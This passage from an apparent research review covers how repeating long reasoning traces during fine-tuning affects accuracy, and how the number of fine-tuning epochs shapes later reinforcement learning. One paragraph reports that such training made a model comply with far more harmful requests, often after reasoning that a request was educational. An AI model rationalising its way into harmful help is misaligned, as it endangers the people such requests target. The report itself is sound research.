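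The benefit of additional data depended on the teacher. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised accuracy by 9.4 points with the 8B teacher but by only 0.2 points with the 0.6B teacher. With the weaker teacher, the share of problems that the student solved at least once fell from a best of 54.0% at the smaller budget to 49.5% at the larger one. Kopiczko and colleagues compare this to earlier work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learning from a weaker one first surpasses it and then gets worse with longer training.

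These results suggest that a developer who can already train for enough epochs still benefits from collecting more traces, if the traces are good. With the 8B teacher and 25,600 updates, training on 1,600 examples for 16 epochs did better than training on 800 examples for 32.

Kopiczko and colleagues then split the 8B teacher's traces by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each group separately, for 6,400 updates. Repetition helped equally with both groups. With 16 epochs over 400 traces, the model trained only on traces with wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 23.4%, 37.3% and 34.2% for the model trained only on traces with correct answers.

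The wrong answers themselves probably didn't help. The teacher fails more often on hard problems, so the correct and incorrect traces cover different problems, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that exposure to harder ones may make up for the mistakes. A cleaner test would pair a correct and an incorrect trace for each problem. A long trace can also contain many correct steps before the error that makes its answer wrong. Other evidence also suggests that traces with errors can be useful training data. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 traces correct, and Yu and colleagues cite a study in which traces paraphrased by a language model, some with errors, were better training data than manually written ones.

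Scores in these experiments seem to vary by at least five points between single runs. After 16 epochs over 400 examples, Olmo3-7B averaged 34.2% with incorrect traces, 31.6% with correct traces, and 26.1% in the earlier experiment, which used both kinds, although a mixture should score somewhere between its two parts. Kopiczko and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so differences of two or three points between neighboring settings mean little, including the difference between correct and incorrect traces. The gains of around 20 points from repetition are too large and too consistent to be noise.

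### How much of the gain comes from finishing

Kopiczko and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 tokens per response. A model still reasoning at that limit has given no answer, which the benchmarks count as a failure. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs. No training example was longer than 10,000 tokens, so an unfinished response was at least three times as long as any of them.

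Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that guessed every time would get about 25%. Olmo3-7B scored only 11.5% after one epoch over 51,200 examples.

In an appendix, Kopiczko and colleagues break down Olmo3-7B's GPQA results at 51,200 updates. The breakdown covers 792 responses, four to each of 198 questions.

| | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished responses | 244 | 488 | 781 |
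| Share finished | 30.8% | 61.6% | 98.6% |
| Correct, out of all responses | 13.3% | 28.2% | 40.0% |
| Correct, out of finished responses | 43.0% | 45.7% | 40.6% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 139 | 265 | 464 |

The overall scores are two to eight points higher than the GPQA scores in the main results for the same settings, but the pattern is the same. Overall accuracy tripled between one and 16 epochs, while accuracy among finished responses fell slightly.

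Overall accuracy equals the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those responses:

$$\text{1 epoch: } 0.308 \times 0.430 = 0.133 \qquad \text{16 epochs: } 0.986 \times 0.406 = 0.400$$

If the one-epoch model had finished 98.6% of its responses and kept its 43.0% accuracy on them, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. By this calculation, finishing more responses accounts for the entire 26.8-point gap, and the reasoning itself did not improve.

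However, a model that has trouble stopping probably finishes more often on problems that need little reasoning, which it is also more likely to get right. The one-epoch model's 43.0% may therefore come mostly from easier questions. The 16-epoch model's 40.6% covers nearly every attempt at every question, including hard ones on which the one-epoch model rarely reached an answer. Its reasoning could therefore have improved considerably without raising the accuracy of finished responses.

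The one-epoch model left 548 responses unfinished and needed 212 more correct answers to match the 16-epoch model. Finishing would explain the whole gap if 38.7% of the unfinished responses would have been correct. If the model had guessed among the four options on each of them, it would have got about 137 right and scored 30.6% overall, which would close about two thirds of the gap. By this rough estimate, most of the benefit of repetition on GPQA seems to come from reaching an answer at all, and at most about a third from better reasoning.

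The same limits don't apply to AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and guessing is almost useless. Budget forcing, a technique from s1, would directly test how much of each problem one-epoch models had already solved in their unfinished responses. When a response gets too long, Muennighoff and colleagues append the marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then has to give its best answer so far.

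Unfinished responses also make pass@k harder to interpret. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved at least once rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32. On GPQA, the one-epoch model finished only about 1.2 of its four attempts per question, while the 16-epoch model finished 3.9. More finished attempts give a model more chances to be right, so pass@k can rise even though repeated training lowers entropy and should make its answers less varied.

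A model that finishes its response is much more useful to a user, whatever the reason it finishes. But the 16-epoch model also gave 464 wrong answers, compared with 139 from the one-epoch model. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the accuracy figures overstate the improvement.

One possible explanation is that the one-epoch model saw too few endings. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that missing endings matter. When they limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, 74% of the s1 examples lost their final part, which usually contained the answer. The resulting model solved 30.0% of AIME 2024 problems, using an average of 20,721 reasoning tokens per problem. A model trained on the complete examples solved 50.0%, using an average of 6,984.

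Missing endings can't explain the results of Kopiczko and colleagues, who trained only on complete traces. Every run of 51,200 updates included 51,200 endings, regardless of how many were repeats. The one-epoch model therefore trained on as many endings as the others, but still failed to learn when to stop. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that a model has to train on the same traces repeatedly before it learns to end them, but they describe the mechanism as an open problem.

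## Why repetition helps long reasoning traces, and when it stops helping

A model normally learns no more from a repeated example than from a new one from the same source, so 16 passes over 3,200 examples should teach it at most as much as one pass over 51,200 new examples, and usually less.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, worked this out for linear regression, which is simple enough to analyze exactly. They define the effective reuse rate as

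$$E(K, N) = \frac{N'}{N}$$

where $N'$ is the smallest number of fresh examples that, in a single pass, gives a test loss as low as $K$ passes over $N$ examples. Each run uses its own best learning rate. For small $K$, the reuse rate is about equal to $K$, so each extra pass is worth nearly as much as new data. For large $K$ it levels off, at a value that rises with $N$. A pretraining experiment with a 0.3-billion-parameter language model agreed. Repeated text was nearly as useful as fresh text for about five epochs, and larger datasets tolerated more repetition.

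Long-CoT results exceed this limit if we measure benchmark accuracy instead of test loss. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with the 8B teacher, one pass over 25,600 traces gave only about half the accuracy of 16 passes over 400. Because 64 times as many traces still didn't match the repeated passes, the reuse rate was above 64, while the theory allows about 16.

The limit still held when measured by loss, because repetition made the models worse at predicting held-out traces. The puzzle is why the same training makes a model better at producing its own solutions but worse at predicting a teacher's. There are four possible explanations: long traces may be too hard to fit in one pass, the one-pass runs may be poorly optimized, fine-tuning may draw out abilities the model already has, or repetition may teach the form of a finished solution.

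### A dip and a recovery

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs and tested it repeatedly along the way. They used 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long trace from Qwen3-32B that reached the correct final answer. At a batch size of 256, each epoch took 80 updates. The table gives averages over three random seeds for AIME 2024, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the programming test LiveCodeBench and IFEval. The last column is the average length of a GPQA-Diamond response.

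| Updates | Epochs | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 24.3% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 39.1% | 40.3% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 48.2% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
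| 640 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Outside mathematics, scores fell sharply within 20 updates, then recovered and passed those of the base model. The IFEval score regained its starting level only between the second and fourth epochs. Ren and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated how well reasoning SFT carries over to other subjects because they stopped training too soon. They saw similar dips and recoveries with traces from DeepSeek-R1, with coding traces and with an IBM Granite model. The pattern was less regular with Google's Gemma.

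The dip and the start of the recovery came during the first epoch, so repetition did not cause them. At the lowest point, the model had trained on 5,120 examples, each seen only once. Repetition can only account for later changes, including the rise on GPQA-Diamond from 46.1% to 63.4%.

Ren and colleagues propose response length as a rough sign of the training stage. In their interpretation, the model first copies the look of long reasoning and later learns to use it. Wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond contained 26.8 backtracking phrases, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", per 1,000 tokens after one epoch and 9.9 after eight. These counts come from fixed lists of phrases, so they measure wording more than reasoning.

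The dip may also have a simpler cause, since many responses probably reached the length limit without giving an answer, as they did in the one-epoch models of Kopiczko and colleagues. Ren and colleagues cut responses off at 32,768 tokens, and at update 20 the average response was longer than 23,000 tokens on five of their nine tests.

### Eight passes against one

Ren and colleagues compared three schedules of 640 updates each to distinguish the effect of repetition from that of longer training. The last row of the table shows their separate one-epoch run, which had only 80 updates.

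| Unique examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 640 | 163,840 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| 2,560 | 8 | 32 | 640 | 20,480 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 640 | 20,480 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| 20,480 | 1 | 256 | 80 | 20,480 | 44.3% | 44.6% | 42.2% |

At a batch size of 32, eight passes over 2,560 examples beat one pass over 20,480 by 13.7 points on AIME 2024 and 13.1 on GPQA-Diamond, with the same number of updates. This confirms the advantage of repetition on different data and in a model about twice as large as those Kopiczko and colleagues used.

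The schedule with 163,840 examples scored highest, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that varied data still helps. But its batches were eight times larger, so it processed eight times as many examples as the other schedules. Its lead could come from the variety, the extra processing, or both.

A shortage of updates explains little of the gap between single-pass training and repetition. Spreading one pass over 640 updates instead of 80 raised scores by 3.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.2 on GPQA-Diamond, far less than the gain from repeating an eighth of the data.

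The learning rate could matter more. The AIME 2024 score reached only 39.0% after two epochs at a fifth of the usual rate, compared with 44.3% after one epoch at the usual rate, so a better-chosen rate might also improve training for one epoch. However, Kopiczko and colleagues still found a large gap when they used a rate tuned for one epoch. Their small batches and 8-bit version of the Adam optimizer are unusual, but Ren and colleagues got the same result with larger batches and a standard optimizer. Poor optimization may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the main reason.

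Some direct evidence supports the idea that long traces are hard to fit. Ren and colleagues compared their trained 14-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one on 11 long training traces. The larger model's biggest advantage was on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. If a few such words matter most, a model may need several passes to learn when to use them.

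The main problem for this explanation is the held-out loss results. If models learned too little from one pass, they should also predict new traces worse than the repeated models, but Kopiczko and colleagues found that the one-pass models predicted them better. Repetition could still improve predictions of a few important tokens without this showing in a loss averaged over thousands of tokens. Comparing the one-pass and repeated models on those tokens alone would test this, but neither team reports doing so.

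### Abilities the model already has

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated training draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining instead of teaching new ones. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ren and colleagues with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Training for eight epochs on Countdown traces raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench. The traces contain trial, error and checking but almost no competition mathematics and no programming, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

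Weaker models gained much less. InternLM2.5-20B, which has more parameters but was initially worse at mathematics, went from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME 2024 after the same Countdown training. Qwen3-1.7B trained for eight epochs on the full set of mathematics traces and did not improve on AIME 2024. Its responses on GPQA-Diamond still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end, so it was still in the stage of long, unproductive answers.

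This explanation, which is close to the one Ye and colleagues gave for LIMO, accounts well for the success of small datasets. But it does not explain why repeating old traces works better than training on new ones, because a single pass over 51,200 traces also demonstrates the same habits 51,200 times.

### The form of a finished solution

Repetition may help by teaching the model to finish its own solutions. A model can get better at this even as it gets worse at predicting a teacher's exact words. The finishing rates reported by Kopiczko and colleagues support this explanation, as do the shrinking responses that Ren and colleagues observed. But it doesn't explain why repetition would teach finishing better than a single pass, since one-pass runs contain just as many endings.

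Confidence might fill that gap. Repetition lowers entropy, so the model samples unlikely tokens less often. This matters in long responses because they have many chances to go wrong. Suppose each token has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an error the model can't recover from. A response of 10,000 tokens then avoids such errors 37% of the time. If the chance falls to one in 100,000, it avoids them 90% of the time. Repeating a few traces could reduce this risk more than a single pass over many varied ones.

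Kopiczko and colleagues connect their results to work on lowering entropy during fine-tuning, but they did not test whether lower entropy causes the improvement. A simple test would be to sample from the one-pass model at a lower temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer without further training. If its accuracy rose to that of the model trained on repeated data, higher confidence would explain most of the improvement.

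None of the four explanations shows why a repeated ending teaches a model to stop when an equal number of different endings does not.

### Traces that leave steps out

The benefit also depends on what the traces show. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications. The training problems had 8, 16 or 24 operations, and the test problems had 32 to 104. The written solutions came in three formats:

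- Explicit traces give every operation and every result.
- Composed traces combine two operations in one line and give only the combined result.
- Implicit traces give the result of every second operation and leave out the operation before it.

Training on 6,000 examples for 64 epochs instead of one improved accuracy with composed traces and lowered it with implicit ones. Composed traces still show which operations to apply, so the model can learn a procedure from them. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that with implicit traces, the model is more likely to memorize or to adapt to the problem lengths in the training data.

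Training on human-written solutions that skip steps gave a similar result in a more realistic setting. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on such solutions to the same mathematics problems. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 6.5% early in training and recovered only to 20.4%. When the model was trained on complete step-by-step solutions, still without long reasoning, its final score was 40.3%.

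In both compressed formats, however, one epoch over 384,000 examples beat 64 epochs over 6,000 at equal compute, the reverse of the long-CoT result. Matsutani and colleagues didn't test any number of epochs in between, and 64 may be too many for a small model. In the long-CoT experiments, Qwen3-4B also got worse well before 64 epochs. Matsutani and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable token, which removes the risk of sampling an unlikely one. If repetition helps by making models more confident, it should therefore help less here.

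### When extra epochs do harm

Ren and colleagues also tried to find out how much long-CoT training is too much. They doubled the number of epochs to 16 and made the learning-rate schedule more aggressive. The table gives the scores at the end of each run.

| Epochs | Peak learning rate | Schedule | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00005 | decaying | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
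| 16 | 0.00005 | decaying | 68.7% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| 16 | 0.00005 | constant | 64.7% | 62.3% | 54.7% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 0.0001 | constant | 37.0% | 49.7% | 30.9% | 49.5% |

With a decaying learning rate, 16 epochs did about as well as eight. A constant learning rate made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, and doubling that rate damaged every skill, including mathematics.

The damage at the high learning rate looks more like unstable training than steady overfitting. The GPQA-Diamond score was 42.3% after 12 epochs, 57.2% after 14 and 49.7% after 16, while the average response length fell from 23,700 tokens to 10,100 and then rose to 16,500. If the model were only memorizing more and more, its score should not have risen 15 points between epochs 12 and 14. Ren and colleagues did not test the high rate with decay, so either the rate or the lack of decay could be responsible.

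Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, describe a milder harm that test accuracy alone does not reveal. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with ordinary step-by-step solutions and compared the model after three and ten epochs. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics close to the training data, was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, but the perplexity of the reference solutions more than quadrupled. Ruan and colleagues call this combination of stable accuracy and rising perplexity over-memorization.

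The extra epochs made the model slightly worse in other ways. Average accuracy on six less familiar tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, although one of the six improved. When Ruan and colleagues added a short, harmless sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" to the GSM8K prompts, accuracy dropped by an average of 1.5 points for the three-epoch model and 4.0 points for the ten-epoch model. They also report less varied answers after the extra epochs.

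The same pattern appeared later with smaller learning rates. The GPQA experiment is weaker evidence because there was little reasoning accuracy to lose. With 300 training examples, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5 over ten epochs, while accuracy settled between 22% and 25%, no better than guessing.

These harms are small compared with the 18-point fall on an unfamiliar disease in the biological reasoning experiments. Over the same range of epochs, Ren and colleagues' models were still improving on unfamiliar subjects. Ren and colleagues started from base models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and trained mostly on mathematics, so a finished chat model could respond differently.

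Safety got worse even under the schedule that worked best for reasoning. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of them before training and with 53.7% after eight epochs on long traces. After eight epochs on the same solutions with the reasoning removed, it complied with 23.3%, so repetition alone can't be the cause. In many of the harmful answers, the model first produced reasoning that justified helping, for example that the request was educational. Compliance averaged 44.8% across the checkpoints of the long-trace run, so it had probably risen well before the eighth epoch, and stopping a little earlier would not have prevented the increase.

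### Timing repetition by forgetting

In all of these experiments, developers fix the number of epochs in advance or stop when a score levels off. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes scheduling repetition by measuring how much the model has memorized. After a model trains on a text, its loss on that text is lower than on unseen text, and the difference shrinks as the model trains on other material. The paper suggests repeating a text only after this difference has nearly disappeared, because by then the model can learn from it again.

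When Zuo and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million parameters, the difference faded after 1 to 5 billion tokens of other text. In a second experiment, they repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics and mixed in varying amounts of web text. With more web text between repetitions, the model could go through the mathematics about 175 times before its test accuracy peaked, instead of 30. The web text also made the data more varied, and adding 6% of it greatly improved results. Spacing can't explain that improvement, because so little text barely lengthens the interval between repetitions. They leave a working scheduler to future work.

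Their rule, applied literally to long-CoT fine-tuning, would exclude the most successful runs. The 3,200 traces that Kopiczko and colleagues repeated 16 times contain at most 32 million tokens, so the model saw each trace again long before a billion tokens had passed. The interval may be different for a larger model in fine-tuning, but nobody has measured it there. Still, those runs improved as the model approached perfect recall of its training traces, which suggests that the best time to repeat a reasoning trace may be before the model has forgotten it.

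## How SFT epochs affect later reinforcement learning

Most recipes for reasoning models follow SFT with reinforcement learning, usually starting from the SFT checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Training for more epochs often raises that accuracy, but it also makes the model more confident, so its answers vary less. Reinforcement learning depends on the model trying different answers to find which ones work. Extra epochs can therefore improve a model's score after SFT but lower its score after reinforcement learning.

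### How confidence weakens the training signal

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, often eight or sixteen, and compares their rewards. A correct response typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group has no effect on the model.

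Extra SFT epochs can make such groups more common:

1. More epochs lower the model's entropy, so it puts most of the probability on one continuation at each point.
2. The responses in a group become more alike.
3. Similar responses tend to be right or wrong together, so more groups have equal rewards.
4. Fewer groups contribute to each update, and the model improves more slowly or stops improving.

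Models with the same accuracy can produce very different numbers of mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect attempts. A model that solves each problem in half of its attempts produces a mixed group almost every time, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest produces none.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, measured the early steps of this process in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Between two and 32 epochs, entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024, while accuracy on 500 mathematics problems barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.8%. Sampling several answers instead of one raised the share of solved problems by 15.3 percentage points after two epochs but only 11.2 points after 32.

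### Smaller gains and lower final scores

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, which let them control the data at every stage. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs, then trained each version with reinforcement learning for eight epochs on 100,000 other examples. Mathematics scores rose until about eight epochs of SFT and then leveled off. Scores on code, logic, tables and commonsense questions peaked at two to four epochs and then declined. Reinforcement learning also produced smaller gains after many epochs of SFT.

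A model that learned more during SFT has less left to learn, so a smaller gain isn't necessarily a sign of damage. Qi and colleagues saw gains shrink in the same way when they trained for a single epoch on increasing numbers of unique examples, up to 400,000, so repetition can't be the cause there. They also used an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares a response's reward with a second model's prediction of it. PPO doesn't group responses, so groups with equal rewards can't directly explain their result.

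Final scores are better evidence of harm. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models on mathematics traces and then trained them with GRPO, measuring average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after each stage. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving through four epochs of SFT, but its score after reinforcement learning leveled off at two. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score well above the base model's but lowered its score after reinforcement learning. Llama3-8B models with higher SFT scores still tended to finish higher, but the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in final scores.

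Repeating SFT data can still improve results after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found in most of their experiments that two epochs over half of a dataset gave higher scores than one epoch over all of it, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. The amount of SFT was the same, so some repetition helped more than new examples did. In one of the exceptions, a comparison with Llama3-8B on a single benchmark, training on unrepeated data gave a score 5% lower after SFT but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning. Some of the models in that comparison also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not account for all of the difference.

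*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that learns to navigate the screens of simulated software. Versions of the model were fine-tuned for one to five epochs before reinforcement learning. The one-epoch version started with the lowest rewards but learned faster than the others and finished with the highest.

### When the ranking reverses

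In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with short reasoning traces and saved checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. From each checkpoint, they ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using GRPO with groups of eight and three random seeds. For this stage, they chose problems that a checkpoint from the middle of the range could solve in some attempts but not all.

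The table shows averages over the seeds. The peak is the highest of the scores measured every 50 steps during reinforcement learning, with 20 samples for each of 40 problems. The pass@10 scores before and after reinforcement learning use 128 samples per problem.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before | Pass@1 before | Pass@10 before | Peak pass@10 during | Pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
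| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best accuracy before reinforcement learning had the lowest peak score during it in every seed. However, in the test with 128 samples, the gap between the first and last checkpoints shrank from 32.5 points to 4.4, and the best starting point moved to 1.9 epochs of SFT. The 5.8-epoch model scored higher in that test than at its peak during training, so the two sets of scores are not closely comparable. Reinforcement learning also lowered pass@10 for every checkpoint, by about 2 points after 1.9 epochs of SFT and about 15 after 5.8. The one-epoch model's accuracy on single attempts, however, roughly doubled to around 30%.

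Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to low entropy and nearly identical responses, but their scores support only part of this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint solved 19% of the problems with one attempt and 70% with ten, so its responses were not yet nearly identical. During reinforcement learning, accuracy in one seed fell to 8.5% by step 50 and to 2.0% by step 200. At step 200, by their calculation, every response in 85% of groups received the same reward, nearly always because every answer was wrong. Equal rewards provide no training signal, which explains why the model couldn't recover but not why its accuracy fell in the first place. They suggest, but did not test, that leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay degraded the model further.

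In the other model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the ranking stayed the same after reinforcement learning, even though entropy also fell by more than half during SFT, from 0.399 after 1.0 epochs to 0.185 after 5.8. Reinforcement learning raised pass@10 slightly at all four SFT depths compared, to between 84.1% and 88.4%. Before reinforcement learning, this model solved 35% to 41% of problems on the first attempt, while Qwen solved 15% to 19%. Qwen was much closer to the level of about 8%, below which most groups of eight have equal rewards. A fall in entropy may therefore do little harm to a model that already succeeds often, but two models from different families are too few to establish this.

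Aphale and Liu also tried two ways to improve results from the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, using one seed. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered peak pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%. Label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over the whole vocabulary during SFT, raised accuracy before reinforcement learning to 60%, but peak pass@10 was only 21.4%. Higher entropy evidently doesn't help if the added probability goes to useless tokens. Equal rewards within groups also don't explain this result well, because a model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts should produce many groups with both successes and failures.

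### Large gradients, little movement

Liu and colleagues describe the damage as a loss of plasticity, meaning that reinforcement learning can no longer change the model effectively. Using the 4-billion-parameter model from the *EvoLM* family, they compared GRPO runs that started from the checkpoints after two and 32 epochs of SFT. The 32-epoch model had much larger gradients throughout reinforcement learning, yet its parameters moved less and its reward rose less.

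Groups with equal rewards contribute no gradient, so large gradients would be surprising if most groups were of this kind. The remaining groups, with mixed rewards, may have produced large gradients that pointed in different directions from step to step and partly canceled out. In a very confident model, an unlikely token that leads to a correct answer also produces a larger gradient than a token to which the model already assigned high probability. Liu and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, but they found that long SFT had moved some parameters very far from their original values and that reinforcement learning did not move them back.

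Their proposed repair first averages the overtrained model's parameters with the base model's, which halves every change SFT made. It then finds the small share of neurons that contribute most to overconfident predictions and resets them to their base values. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests and three tests of other subjects, with the two groups weighted equally.

| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After |
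|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 epochs, averaged with the base model | not reported | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 5.4% | 17.5% |

Averaging alone recovered all the performance lost through the extra 30 epochs. The full repair nearly halved the score before reinforcement learning but gave the best score after it, so a developer choosing by SFT accuracy would have rejected the repaired model. Applying the repair to the two-epoch checkpoint raised the final average from 17.0% to 17.6%, although results in mathematics were slightly worse.

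The evidence from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model trained to act as a customer service agent, is weaker. The longer-trained version finished at 52.5% on average and the moderately trained one at 53.8%. The longer-trained version was 8.0 points worse on retail tasks but 3.8 points better on airline tasks. The repaired version reached 53.9%.

### Starting too early

Stopping SFT as soon as possible is not the answer either. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on between 1,000 and 889,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and began reinforcement learning at different points. They divided SFT into stages according to validation loss:

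- The model is still adapting while the loss is clearly falling.
- It is stable while the loss is within 2% of its minimum.
- Mild overfitting covers a rise of 2% to 10% above the minimum.
- Severe overfitting begins at 10%.

On the largest dataset, starting reinforcement learning while the model was still adapting gave an estimated final ceiling of 80.7 points. Ten times as much SFT brought the model into the stable stage and raised the estimated ceiling to 84.0. The stable stage was also the best starting point for most of the smaller datasets. For 102,000 easy problems, starting during mild overfitting worked best, but the ceiling dropped quickly once overfitting became severe. Ding and colleagues therefore advise running SFT until validation loss levels off and stopping well before it has risen by 10%.

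They estimated these ceilings by extrapolating fitted curves to unlimited reinforcement learning. In a check with Llama3.2-3B, they used the best score within 200 steps instead, and starting from the stable stage again did better than starting earlier (70.4 versus 65.5).

Even one epoch of SFT can be too long. *SignalReasoner* (Sun, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B for one epoch on 3,542 examples, many of them wireless communications problems. Validation loss fell to about 0.684, then rose to near 0.71 by the end. Reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than from an earlier one, though Sun gives no figures for the difference. The loss had risen by only about 4%, which is mild overfitting by the stages above.

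The same advice would rule out Kopiczko and colleagues' most accurate long-CoT models, whose held-out loss had risen substantially by 16 or 32 epochs. The experiments ended with SFT, so they don't show whether those models would have gained less from reinforcement learning.

### Why the best number of epochs differs

| Study | Model | SFT data | Measure | Best starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
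| Qi and colleagues | EvoLM, 1B | 100,000 mathematics examples | accuracy | about 8 epochs for mathematics, 2 to 4 for other subjects |
| Kang and colleagues | Mistral, 12B | long mathematics traces | accuracy | about 2 epochs |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen, 3B | 5,000 short coding traces | pass@10 | 1.0 or 1.9 epochs, depending on the test |
| Aphale and Liu | DeepSeek, 6.7B | 5,000 short coding traces | pass@10 | 1.9 epochs, by a small margin |
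| Liu and colleagues | EvoLM, 4B | mathematics | accuracy | 2 epochs, compared only with 32 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen, 7B | 1,000 to 889,000 long mathematics traces | estimated ceiling | near the lowest validation loss |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the smallest model tolerated the most epochs in mathematics and the largest leveled off after two. But the amount of training in an epoch varies widely. Aphale and Liu's longest run, 5.8 epochs over 5,000 examples, processed 29,000 examples counting repeats, while a single epoch for Qi and colleagues contained 100,000. Learning-rate schedules differed too. Qi and colleagues let the rate decay fully in each run, while Liu and colleagues kept it constant, as did Aphale and Liu. Ren and colleagues found a constant rate more damaging over many epochs.

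The type of example probably matters too. Kang and colleagues trained on long traces and limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, so a one-epoch model that couldn't finish within the limit would have earned few rewards. That may be why a second epoch still helped after reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu's coding traces had a median length of 518 tokens, so there may have been less to gain from repeating them.

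The best length of SFT also depends on the measure. Longer SFT gives higher accuracy on familiar problems, while shorter SFT gives better results on tests of other subjects, as was the case before reinforcement learning. However, using pass@10 can't fully explain the reversal in Qwen, because single-attempt accuracy also ended up lower after long SFT.

### Which signals predicted the final result

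Kang and colleagues tested whether other measurements of an SFT model predict its final score better than accuracy does. The table gives each measurement's rank correlation with the result after reinforcement learning, where 1 means the models are in the same order on both and −1 means the order is reversed. The correlations for validation loss treat a lower loss as predicting a better result. The last column comes from Aphale and Liu and uses peak pass@10.

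| Signal before reinforcement learning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
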